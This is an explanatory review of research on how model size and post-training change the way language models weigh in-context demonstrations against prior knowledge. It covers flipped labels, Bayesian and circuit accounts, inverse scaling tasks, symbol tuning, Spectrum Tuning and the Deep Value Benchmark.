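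The ratio of P to R is more informative here than the flipped margin alone. If both parts grew by the same factor, the model would become more confident but still favour the same label. Between 4 and 8 billion parameters, R grew by 36%. If P had also grown by 36%, the flipped margin would have risen from 0.35 to 0.48. It rose to 1.05, so most of the increase came from a change in the ratio.

P corresponds to the log prior odds in the formula with the weight b, and R corresponds to b times the evidence. The match is loose because even flipped demonstrations help the model recognise that the task is about animals and food, so P is not quite what it would answer without demonstrations.

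*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, a 2025 paper subtitled "Why Small LLMs Cannot Flip Their Labels", treats label words as anchors rather than neutral symbols. It cites earlier findings that changing "positive" to "great" can move accuracy by tens of points. The behavior of Gao and Gao's smallest model is consistent with this view, although its demonstrations offset the meaning of the words almost exactly.

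Gao and Gao found readers, brakes and a working gate at all four sizes, and concluded that following flipped labels needs no new component. That holds within Qwen3 but may not hold in other model families. They also examined OLMo-2, whose developers release checkpoints from throughout training. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to match labels by class, but the 1-billion-parameter model never did, even after 4 trillion tokens of training. Small models from different families may therefore fail for different reasons.

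It is less certain why larger models give the examples more weight. The gate does not explain it, because its effect did not increase with size. Gao and Gao point to the brakes on word meaning, whose combined effect was 1.7, 2.1, 3.6 and 4.0 nats from the smallest model to the largest, and to the readers, whose effect also grew. The brakes' effect and the flipped margin both rise with size, but not in proportion. From 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, the brakes' effect grew by about 1.5 nats while the margin rose by 0.21. From 4 to 8 billion, the effect grew by 0.4 nats while the margin rose by 0.70. Gao and Gao calculated the combined effects by disabling heads one at a time and adding up the results, but they screened 640 heads in each of the two larger models and only 288 in each of the smaller ones. Four models are also too few to show that the brakes cause the trend.

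The account covers models of up to 8 billion parameters on two-class tasks with short sentences, brief labels and about a dozen demonstrations. Wei and colleagues' PaLM models went up to 540 billion parameters. The same mechanism may operate in those larger models, but nobody has traced it there.

Post-training changed R and P differently than increasing model size did. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, R was 7.30 and P was 6.75, compared with 2.87 and 2.52 in the base model. Both had grown about 2.5 times, so their ratio barely changed (0.92 against 0.88) and the flipped margin was still small, at 0.55. Post-training therefore made this model's answers more confident without making either the demonstrations or the words clearly outweigh the other. Gao and Gao had expected only P to rise. The heads they had identified in the base model still preserved 79% of R when every other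 head's contribution to the final answer came from a different prompt.

### More features and more noise

The lookup can use only classes that the model already represents. In Gao and Gao's tests, some rules, such as sorting words by their third letter, never worked, however many demonstrations they gave. When they inserted the missing class information by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. A larger model might therefore learn more from demonstrations simply because it represents more features of the text.

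Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, developed a mathematical theory around that idea. In the simpler of their two settings, a one-layer network has to predict a number from examples, and its size is the number of features, r, that it can use. They proved that the best small network keeps only the features that vary most in the data. A larger network adds less important ones. With M demonstrations, the expected error is approximately:

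error = missed signal + [(r + 1) × captured signal + r × missed signal + r × label noise] ÷ M

A larger r reduces the missed signal, but every added feature also lets in some noise. Suppose half of the useful signal lies in two main features and half in four minor ones, and there are 16 demonstrations. With the total signal set to 1, the errors are:

| Labels | Network with two features | Network with six features |
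|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Noise of 1 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The larger network does better with clean labels and slightly worse with noisy ones. Shi and colleagues reached a similar result for a two-layer network, measuring size by the number of attention heads. When two of eight features matter, the smaller network picks up half as much noise as the larger one.

This could explain why random labels hurt larger models more. It does not explain the effect of flipped labels, because reversing every label creates a consistent rule, not noise. The one-layer network makes its prediction by multiplying each label by a number that depends only on the inputs, then adding the results. Reversing the sign of every label therefore reverses the prediction exactly, whatever the network's size. The small network in the theory also has no prior in favour of the usual answer, whereas such a prior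 seems to stop small language models from following flipped labels.

Shi and colleagues also tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five tasks, using 16 demonstrations. As they flipped more labels, accuracy fell further in the larger models, both base and chat versions, but stayed fairly flat in the small ones. This extends the behavioural trend well beyond the sizes Gao and Gao examined. In another test, they added an irrelevant sentence to film-review snippets. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 attended mainly to the original text, while the 70-billion-parameter version attended to both. That fits the idea that larger models are more easily distracted, but the test compared only two models.

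### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) took a different approach in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They observed that the sentences in a training document usually share properties such as a topic and a format, which they call a concept. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. It does the same with a prompt that pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian", and so infers that a nationality should follow Marie Curie's name.

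Mathematically, the model averages the predictions of every concept it knows, weighted by how probable each concept is given the prompt. Each demonstration multiplies a wrong concept's weight by a factor that is below one on average, so the right concept eventually dominates. Xie and colleagues proved this for artificial text. Their proof requires the demonstrations to distinguish the right concept clearly enough to outweigh the confusion caused by placing unrelated examples side by side, which ordinary documents rarely do.

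Flipped labels are hard to explain on this account, because few documents call good films "negative". The Stanford AI Lab blog suggests that a concept may combine several simpler ones, such as a familiar task and a swap of its labels. A model could then infer a combination it had never met in training, though it would start with a low prior probability for that combination.

Model size plays no role in the theory, because the theory assumes a model that fits its training text perfectly. But when Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text, those with more parameters learned better from demonstrations, even when they were no better at predicting the training text. The researchers did not establish why.

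Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the Bayesian account into a formula that researchers can fit to a model's results. In its simplest form there are two candidate tasks, the one in the demonstrations and an alternative. Each has a prior probability, ρ₁ or ρ₂, and gives each demonstration a probability, q₁ or q₂. After n demonstrations, the probability that the model gives to the next correct example is:

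(ρ₁ × q₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂ × q₂^(Kn+1)) ÷ (ρ₁ × q₁^(Kn) + ρ₂ × q₂^(Kn))

K measures how efficiently the model uses each demonstration, and has the same role as the weight b. Suppose the flipped task has a prior of 1%, and each demonstrated label has a probability of 90% under the flipped task and 10% under the ordinary one. After three demonstrations, a model with K = 1 gives the next flipped label a probability of 80%. A model with K = 0.5 gives it 27%, and needs six demonstrations to reach 80%.

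If K rose with size, that alone could make larger models follow flipped labels sooner. Arora and colleagues found some support for this in toy networks of up to 114 million parameters. Longer demonstrations, which carry more information, raised K, particularly in the larger networks. Size also affected the prior, which moved more slowly in the larger networks towards whichever of five artificial tasks they were trained further on.

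Arora and colleagues also fitted the formula to language models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. It worked about as well as three formulas with no Bayesian basis. The average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They therefore do not claim that language models are Bayesian learners. A good fit shows only that the formula can summarise how a model's answers change with more demonstrations.

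Neither a fixed b nor a constant K fits the plateau with flipped labels. Bigelow and colleagues instead let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations. Their version's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as demonstrations led it to take on personas such as a narcissist. All the language models they tested had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of size.

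*Belief or Circuitry?* uses the same kind of slowing evidence and gives a formula for the point at which a model switches to a new rule:

demonstrations needed = (initial log odds against the rule ÷ strength of the evidence)^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

With a higher α, evidence accumulates more slowly as demonstrations are added. If α is 0.5, the initial log odds are 4 against the rule and the strength is 1, the model needs 16 demonstrations to reach even odds. Doubling the strength cuts that to 4. A modest improvement in how a larger model uses its examples could therefore look like a sudden new ability in an experiment with a fixed number of demonstrations.

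Direct tests give the Bayesian account less support. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models' stated beliefs are consistent with one another and whether they match a separately calculated correct answer. Across its scenarios, models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated their beliefs from the prompt.

### Inference or copying

A simpler explanation is that the model may just repeat labels from the prompt. Liu (2026) tested this in *In-Context Fixation* with demonstrations that all had the same label. The models read short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", and had to answer "dog" or "cat". Six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters classified only 0 to 12% of dog descriptions correctly when all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced.

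Liu acknowledges that this result alone does not contradict the Bayesian account. If dogs and cats were equally common, eight "cat" labels in a row would occur by chance once in 256 prompts, whereas the rule "always answer cat" would produce them every time. Even a model that started with odds of 100:1 against that rule should favour it after eight "cat" labels.

The effect of demonstration order is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. In Liu's test, placing one correct "dog" demonstration after seven "cat" ones raised accuracy from 0 to 100%, while placing it before them had no effect. Simple Bayesian inference from independent examples would treat the two prompts alike, because the "dog" demonstration is strong evidence against a constant answer wherever it appears.

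Liu's main argument against the Bayesian account relies on nonsense labels. When the demonstrations used a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", the models gave those five words 42 to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that labels with no pattern are uninformative, so a Bayesian model should return to the sensible answer. But the labels do carry information, because eight demonstrations without a single "dog" or "cat" suggest that the task does not use those words. The Stanford AI Lab account already treats the set of possible answers as part of the evidence.

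Liu also looked at the intermediate layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model given only "cat" demonstrations. The middle layers favoured "dog" for nearly every description of a dog, and the later layers replaced it with "cat". Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the correct answer and then discard it. But Bayes' rule constrains the final probabilities, not the order of the steps that produce them. A model could first identify the animal and then work out which label the prompt calls for.

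Models sometimes answer with labels that are not in the prompt. In a version with four animals, Liu left "dog" out of the demonstrations, then tested the models on descriptions of dogs. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia answered correctly 1% of the time, compared with 44% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama and 46% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of model size. The 8-billion-parameter model had the widest gap between balanced and identical labels, at 86 points, but only because it did best with balanced labels. It and the smallest model both scored 0% when every label was "cat".

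Gao and Gao's circuit suggests how copying and inference can both be part of the explanation. The circuit's readers copy labels from the prompt, but they select them by the class of the sentence, so changing one demonstration's sentence changes the model's answer even when all the labels stay the same. If every label is "cat", this lookup can only return "cat", however well the model recognises a dog. If both labels are present, the lookup can follow a reversed rule without the model stating the rule or calculating its probability.

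## When post-training or a strong prior weakens the effect

Much of the evidence that larger models follow demonstrations more closely comes from base models, such as PaLM and the Qwen3 models that Gao and Gao examined. Most people use assistants instead, and many companies restrict access to the underlying base models. Results from base models apply to assistants only if post-training roughly preserves the balance between demonstrations and prior knowledge. It did so in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, but not in Flan-PaLM, which largely failed to follow flipped labels.

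### Eliciting a skill and adapting to a person

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of demonstrations. One is capability elicitation, where the demonstrations bring out something the model can already do, such as translating a sentence, and there is usually one right answer. The other is in-context steerability, where the model must move away from its prior expectations to fit new information in the prompt. Writing an email in a user's style requires steerability, because the model cannot know the style before it sees samples. Inferring a person's values also requires it, because training cannot tell the model what that person will choose.

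To measure steerability, Sorensen and colleagues assembled Spectrum Suite, which has more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. The tasks include survey answers, preferences between chatbot replies and draws from random distributions, and many consist of several answers from the same person. They compared how well the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) predicted an answer from the ones before it. They tried three prompt formats on the instruction-tuned models and counted only the best, so poor results are unlikely to be due to an unsuitable format.

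| Accuracy after instruction tuning | Significantly lower | Unchanged | Significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability tasks (76 comparisons) | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| General capability tasks (24 comparisons) | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The published counts in each row add up to one less than the total. Two of the seven gains on steerability tasks came from predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what post-training optimises. The capability tasks used the same procedure, so instruction tuning had not simply made the models worse at reading demonstrations.

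Instruction tuning worsened results more widely when Sorensen and colleagues measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual answer. Loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. It rose after instruction tuning in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it rose in 11, was unchanged in 11 and fell in 3.

One of the tasks uses the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about beliefs and values. The models received up to 21 of a respondent's answers and predicted the next. The table converts the loss into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model assigned to the respondent's actual answer, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

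| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | Probability of the actual answer | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 42.1% → 40.4% | 22% → 1.7% | 1.5 → 22.3 points |
| Qwen3 | 41.1% → 40.6% | 18% → 1.3% | 2.0 → 19.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.6% → 39.4% | 21% → 17% | 1.2 → 2.4 points |

The instruction-tuned models' accuracy fell by only about two points or less, but Gemma and Qwen had become far too sure of their best guesses. Gao and Gao's result for instruction-tuned Qwen3, in which both influences on the answer had grown about 2.5 times, suggests how this can happen. Suppose a base model gives odds of 4:1 in favour of an answer that turns out to be wrong. Multiplying its log odds by 2.5 leaves its first choice unchanged but raises the odds to 32:1, so the probability of the actual answer drops from 20% to 3%.

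Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the loss of steerability, which they did not test. Instruction tuning may create priors too strong for demonstrations to override, train too heavily on tasks with a single right answer, or overfit to particular benchmarks. One of their experiments is weak evidence against the single-answer explanation. They trained base models on 3,900 sequences from either capability tasks or Spectrum Suite, and the resulting models were almost equally steerable. But ordinary post-training uses far more data and, unlike both of these datasets, rarely puts many examples of one task in the same prompt.

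The comparisons also average over prompts with few and many examples, so a lower average could mean that a model learned less from each answer or that it started from a worse guess about people in general.

### Training a model to adapt

Spectrum Tuning further trains a base model on about 38,800 sequences. Each sequence has a task description followed by examples in random order, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. The model learns only from predicting the answers, not the description or the questions. For the first answer, it has only the description, so it does best by matching the distribution of real answers. For every later answer, it can also use the earlier ones. The procedure drops the description from about one sequence in five, leaving only the examples.

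On tasks from sources not used in training, the new models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy changed less, staying about the same in ten comparisons, rising in three and falling in two. On the World Values Survey, Qwen3 improved from 41.1% to 44.3%, while Gemma and Llama gained half a point or less. The method therefore mostly preserves what the base model could already do and makes its probabilities more reliable.

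Models trained with this method generally did worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard capability tests and often missed specific requirements, such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues have not yet applied the method to models above 14 billion parameters.

Before Spectrum tuning, the instruction-tuned models' loss on multiple-choice tasks was 2.6 times that of the standard Spectrum-tuned models. Afterwards, it was only 8% higher, so most of the damage from instruction tuning was reversible without adding parameters.

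### Familiar phrases and meanings

A strong prior can also stop a base model from following its prompt, and greater size can make this worse. In 2022, a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, analysed the 11 winners from 99 submissions. Three of them set the prompt against something familiar:

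- **Resisting Correction** asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake.
- **Memo Trap** asks for an altered saying, such as one in which absence makes the heart grow "heavy".
- **Redefine** gives a symbol or word a new meaning, for example by setting π to 462, and then asks for the first digit of π.

On these tasks, people agreed with the intended answer on every item the organisers had them check. On Memo Trap, accuracy fell steadily with scale in most model families, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. On Redefine, the largest model in each family did worse than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues proposed that larger models draw more on what they learned in training and so rely less on the prompt. They measured scale by training computation, which depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters.

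Post-training sometimes made the problem worse. On Resisting Correction, the decline was steeper in two model families that had been further trained on human ratings, even though such training is meant to make models follow instructions.

Another winning task, Hindsight Neglect, produced the opposite failure. The model had to judge whether a bet was sensible after seeing ten correctly labelled examples in which every sensible bet won and every foolish one lost. The test item broke that pattern, for instance with a foolish bet that won. Small models scored near chance, while many larger ones answered wrongly because they had learned from the examples to judge a bet by its outcome.

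These trends can reverse in models that are larger still. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four and rose throughout on one. They also tried adding one worked example to each prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the three tasks above, where each item has two answer choices.

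| Task | Added example | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | No | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Resisting Correction | Yes | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
| Memo Trap | No | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Memo Trap | Yes | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| Redefine | No | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Redefine | Yes | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |

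The recoveries without an added example are incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest model did worse than the smallest on both Resisting Correction and Memo Trap. The smallest model is an imperfect baseline, because its developers trained it on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion. It scored 54.6% on Memo Trap, close to chance, so the drop to 33.5% probably reflects better knowledge of famous sayings rather than a lost ability to follow instructions.

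Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest, without testing the idea, that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as completing the saying in its usual form. In their account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones can do only the distractor, and the largest can ignore it. The contest's organisers used Redefine as an example of a distractor task in their announcement of the second-round winners, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, but their later paper put it among the tasks with a strong prior. The classification affects what to expect from larger models, because a distractor should stop misleading models once they are capable enough, whereas a prior could keep getting stronger with size.

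### One instruction against many examples

Larger models followed redefinitions less but flipped labels more, even though both conflict with what the models learned in training. The amount of evidence may explain the difference. A redefinition usually appears once, whereas in the flipped-label experiments Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues gave their models up to 32 demonstrations of the same reversed rule, so a small improvement in how a model reads each one adds up.

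The table below shows how this could work in two hypothetical models. The larger model has a prior ten times stronger, but it also extracts more information from both the instruction and the demonstrations.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds for the usual meaning | 100:1 | 1,000:1 |
| Likelihood ratio of one instruction | 60 | 200 |
| Probability given to the new meaning after the instruction | 38% | 17% |
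| Likelihood ratio of each demonstration | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Probability given to the new meaning after 32 demonstrations | 17% | 82% |

The larger model does worse with the instruction and better with the demonstrations, though its prior is the same in both tests. The numbers are only illustrative. The calculation also assumes that every demonstration counts equally, but the plateau that Kossen and colleagues found contradicts this assumption.

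The content of the examples matters as well as their number. On Redefine, one worked example was enough to stop PaLM's performance from declining with size. The example includes another redefinition and an answer that uses it, which shows that redefinitions in the prompt should be taken literally. The standard prompt for Resisting Correction already contains examples, but they are ordinary sentences without mistakes. The rules "copy exactly" and "write correctly" give the same output on such sentences, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The two rules give different outputs when a sentence contains a mistake, and adding an example that copied a mistake unchanged raised the largest model's accuracy from 82.7% to 98.4%.

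More examples did not always remove the trend. McKenzie and colleagues tested three families of base models with up to 72 examples. The examples improved accuracy at every size for Anthropic's models on Memo Trap and for DeepMind's Gopher models on Redefine, but in both cases accuracy still declined towards the largest sizes.

### Newer models

A single redefinition is now enough to override the prior in some models. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports a retest on the 1,244 Redefine items, in which GPT-6 Astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of items and GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%. Without the redefinition, both used the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they still had the prior and one sentence overrode it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the stated meaning on only 63.0% of items. The three models differ in training as well as size, so it is unclear from these results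 which caused the difference.

By contrast, the earlier study *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) gave new values to physical constants and units of measurement, and found that performance fell as models got larger. The larger models were also more confident in their wrong answers.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) allows a closer comparison of size and training. It contains 1,012 questions in English and Chinese whose instructions go against habits that assistants pick up in post-training, such as requests for deliberately wrong answers or for code without comments. On the English half, the instruction-tuned Qwen3 scored 30.4 with 30 billion parameters and 40.3 with 235 billion. The "thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering, scored 49.2 and 54.2 at the same sizes. The smaller thinking model therefore beat an instruction-tuned model nearly eight times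 its size. Parameter count can't explain that gap, which combines the effects of different post-training and more computation per answer.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, ran nine of the older, prize-winning tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini with different amounts of reasoning. Accuracy mostly stayed level or improved as reasoning got longer, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on Memo Trap with extended reasoning than without it.

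### Symbol tuning

If ordinary instruction tuning teaches a model to rely on the meanings of labels, training on labels without meanings might undo this. Wei, Hou and colleagues tested this idea on Flan-PaLM in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023). They took 22 text datasets, removed the instructions and replaced the labels with symbols drawn from about 30,000 numbers, words and strings of letters. The model had to infer the task from the examples alone, with 2 to 10 examples per label in each training prompt.

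They then tested flipped labels on datasets that neither stage of tuning had used. They scored the answers against the flipped labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score above chance. Before symbol tuning, Flan-PaLM scored far below chance at every size. Symbol tuning raised its average accuracy by 26.5 points with 8 billion parameters, 33.7 with 62 billion and 34.0 with 540 billion, although the symbol-tuning data contained no flipped labels. That brought the models back to the level of the PaLM base models or slightly above it.

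Even so, average accuracy was not significantly better than guessing. The tuned models clearly followed flipped labels on some datasets, including one about telling subjective sentences from objective ones, but not on others. On average, symbol tuning removed most of the models' bias toward prior knowledge but did not make them clearly rely more on the demonstrations. The test prompts had only four examples per label, a quarter of the number in the original flipped-label experiments, so a stronger result might have required more examples.

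The change lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 6 to 7 points when the labels had their ordinary meanings, while the larger models gained 1 to 4 points. Some of the small model's improvement on flipped labels may therefore come from a weaker prior rather than better use of the examples. Mixing in ordinary instruction data might protect the prior, but it limits the gain on flipped labels, where accuracy kept rising with the share of symbol data. With arbitrary labels, a mixture with only 16% symbol data was enough to improve results.

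Wei, Hou and colleagues found that most of the change from symbol tuning came within the first 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, compared with 40,000 steps for the original instruction tuning of the two smaller models. With arbitrary labels and a written instruction, this short period of training brought the model with 8 billion parameters to 58.2%, slightly above the 57.0% of the ordinary Flan-PaLM with 62 billion, which is nearly eight times as large.

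### What belongs to size and what to training

The effect of size is clearest among models trained with the same recipe, as within the PaLM and Qwen3 base families. But size strengthens a model's prior as well as its use of demonstrations, so whether a larger model follows its prompt more or less depends on how much evidence the prompt contains. This is why larger models can be more likely to follow flipped labels but less likely to follow a single redefinition.

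Training largely determines how a model of a given size weighs examples against prior knowledge, since instruction tuning and symbol tuning moved the same PaLM models in opposite directions. Results also differ between small models from different families. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, and none learned a coherent reversed rule from flipped demonstrations, but Gao and Gao's 8-billion-parameter base model favoured the reversed labels on simpler tasks. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how closely an unfamiliar assistant will follow its examples.

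There is less evidence on how model size affects predictions about individual people. Sorensen and colleagues showed that instruction tuning often makes these predictions worse, but they tested only one model size per family, between 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their results don't show whether instruction tuning harms larger models less, or harms them more because they have more prior knowledge to fall back on.

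## A test that separates values from surface features

In the flipped-label experiments, the demonstrations supported one rule, and the researchers tested whether the model would follow it. But a person's choices often fit two rules equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues designed the Deep Value Benchmark to find out which one a language model adopts. Every demonstration links a value to a surface feature, so both predict the user's choices perfectly, and the test question then separates them.

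The surface feature can be a writing style. Suppose a user always picks an AI agent that avoids harming people and writes formally over one that cares about fairness and writes informally. The model must then predict whether the user will pick a formal agent that cares about fairness or an informal one that avoids harm. If it predicts the informal agent, it has followed the value rather than the style.

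In an item that Ashkinaze and colleagues print in full, a user is choosing software for legal work, and the prompt contains four earlier choices. The surface feature is how often the agent reports back.

| | Option with the user's value | Option with the other value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Avoids harm, frequent updates (always chosen) | Corrects past errors, few updates |
| Test question | Avoids harm, few updates | Corrects past errors, frequent updates |

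The model then has to predict which option the user would more likely choose, based on the previous choices. It must answer only "Option A" or "Option B".

### The deep value generalization rate

The deep value generalization rate is the share of test questions on which the model picks the option with the user's value:

rate = answers that follow the value ÷ all answers

A rate of 1 means the model always followed the value, and 0 means it always followed the surface feature. A rate of 0.5 is ambiguous, because a model that guessed would also score 0.5. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 can therefore mean that a model paid more attention to values or that it answered more randomly.

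The rate counts answers without measuring the model's confidence in them. If a model assigned the surface feature a slightly higher probability than the value in every case, and always gave the more probable answer, it would score 0, the same as a model that was certain of the surface feature. A rate of 0.30 therefore does not mean that a model assigns a 30% probability to the value being the user's real reason.

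### Where the items came from

The benchmark uses 11 values. Six are duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross: beneficence, fidelity, justice, non-maleficence (not harming others), reparation and self-improvement. Ashkinaze and colleagues left out a seventh, gratitude, because it was unclear what a grateful AI agent would do differently. The other five come from Schwartz's list: security, conformity, tradition, universalism and benevolence. The researchers reworded every value as a rule for AI agents, so that fidelity became "An Agent should be honest and truthful". The benchmark therefore covers what people want from AI agents, which is narrower than what they value in general.

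Ashkinaze and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate pairs of opposite surface features, such as formal and informal address. They had 38 pairs after removing duplicates, and kept 20 after the first of three studies with online crowdworkers. In that study, 28 people rated pairs on a scale from −2 (a difference in deep values) to +2 (a difference in shallow preferences). The values averaged −0.98 and the candidate features 0.34. With neutral ratings excluded, people put 70% of the pairs on the expected side of the scale. With only the 20 chosen features, the figure is 91%, partly because the same ratings helped to choose them.

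Another 13 people judged how widely each feature applied and whether the public would be evenly split on it. The selection favoured pairs with an even split, but these were scarce. The raters expected an even split in only 22.5% of their ratings, and in 38.6% they expected many more people to prefer one option. Some of the features may therefore matter to people more than the word "shallow" implies.

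The scenarios cover eight fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Ashkinaze and colleagues took the fields from a list of AI start-ups and the tasks from a US government database of occupations. For each field, they sampled 50 combinations of two values and two opposite features, for a total of 400. A language model then wrote 40 demonstrations and 40 test scenarios for each combination, and no real person made any of the choices.

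According to the method description, each prompt contained 5, 20 or 40 demonstrations, but the smallest number in the results and the printed item is 4. Each model received 12,000 test questions, one per prompt, with ten for every combination and prompt length. The order of the two options varied at random. Each value was the preferred one in some trials and the rejected one in others, so a model's own bias toward that value would sometimes help and sometimes hurt its performance.

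The other two human studies checked the written options. In one, 20 people learned which of two values a user preferred and predicted which agent the user would choose. They picked the agent with that value in 91% of 200 trials. In the other, 21 people matched options to their combinations of value and feature, with 98% accuracy over 210 trials. The first study gives better evidence that the values are recognisable, because people in the second could have relied on the surface feature alone.

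Both studies used options that paired value and feature as the demonstrations did. Neither checked the recombined options in the test questions, and recombining can make it less clear which value an option represents. In the legal item, for example, the option meant to represent correcting past errors describes resolving "potential" communication errors, which sounds more like preventing harm. None of the studies asked people to do the benchmark's own task, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

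### Results for the nine models

The models gave a usable answer in 97% of trials, and their overall rate was 0.30. Every model scored below 0.5.

| Model | Deep value generalization rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.28–0.41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.35–0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.22–0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.20–0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.34–0.38 |
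| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.18–0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.19–0.30 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.34–0.40 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.18–0.30 |

These intervals account for each model's tendency to follow some values more than others. Without that adjustment, they shrink to about ±0.01.

Adding demonstrations barely changed the rate, which was 0.31 with the fewest and 0.30 with 20 or 40. Bayes' rule predicts this when every demonstration fits both rules equally well.

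The rate depended more on which value the user preferred. It was 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism, and lowest for fidelity and self-improvement. To explore why, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate how common and how distinctive each value is, from 1 to 10. Each extra point for distinctiveness was associated with about 25% higher odds of following the value, enough to raise a rate from 0.30 to 0.35. Each extra point for commonness was associated with about 14% lower odds. These are only correlations, but the result for tradition makes sense, since respect for culture and religion probably stands out in a description of accounting software.

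The field of work had a smaller effect, with higher rates in commerce, healthcare and finance than in communication, education and customer service. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not report rates for individual surface features. That breakdown would be useful because a user may care a lot about how often an agent interrupts them and very little about whether it uses their first name.

The models also tended to give the same answers, with two models agreeing on 74% of questions on average. If each had followed the value on a random 30% of questions, they would have agreed on only 58%. Something in the questions therefore leads different models toward the same answers, so the nine scores are not independent evidence.

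The low average may be partly due to how the benchmark words the options. The instructions for writing them forbade naming the values but not the surface features. In the legal item, all four descriptions of the preferred agent mention keeping the user updated, while its concern about harm takes a different form each time, such as avoiding pitfalls, cross-checking information or preventing mistakes. As in the example of the family doctors, the surface feature is easier to find than the value.

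### When the prompt names the values

Ashkinaze and colleagues had language models do the same two checks on the written options that people had done. When the prompt stated which of two values the user preferred, the models picked the agent with that value 95.3% of the time. When the prompt listed the two combinations of value and feature, the models matched them to the right options 98.7% of the time. The models had to work out which option was which, although the paper describes these prompts as telling them what each option embodied.

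Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models struggle to infer on their own which value lies behind a series of choices. The high scores show that the models can recognise a named value in a description. But these checks kept each value paired with its original surface feature, so they did not test whether a model that knew the user's value would follow it when the surface feature favoured the other option.

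A follow-up experiment on 1,302 of the questions told the models to go by the user's underlying values rather than shallow preferences, without naming the value. This instruction raised the average rate from 0.30 to 0.33. Six of the nine models improved significantly, and the best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.44. Asking for a 50-word rationale before the answer lowered the average to 0.25. The rationales often mentioned the surface features, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that writing about these features gave them more influence.

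They say the cause of the low rates is unclear. They suggest the rates may be linked to language models' poor results on other tests of abstraction, because a value is more abstract than a surface feature.

### Larger and smaller models

Ashkinaze and colleagues compared models within the same family. Only the Llama models have published parameter counts. The sizes of the Gemini and GPT models are inferred from names such as "nano", "mini" and "Flash-Lite".

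The smaller model had the higher rate in three of five comparisons, and the average absolute difference was 0.07. The Llama comparison is the most informative because the model sizes are known. The rate was 0.37 for the model with 8 billion parameters and 0.24 for the one with 70 billion. GPT-4.1 also had a much lower rate than GPT-4.1 nano, but almost the same rate as GPT-4.1 mini. For Gemini, the larger model's rate was 0.06 higher.

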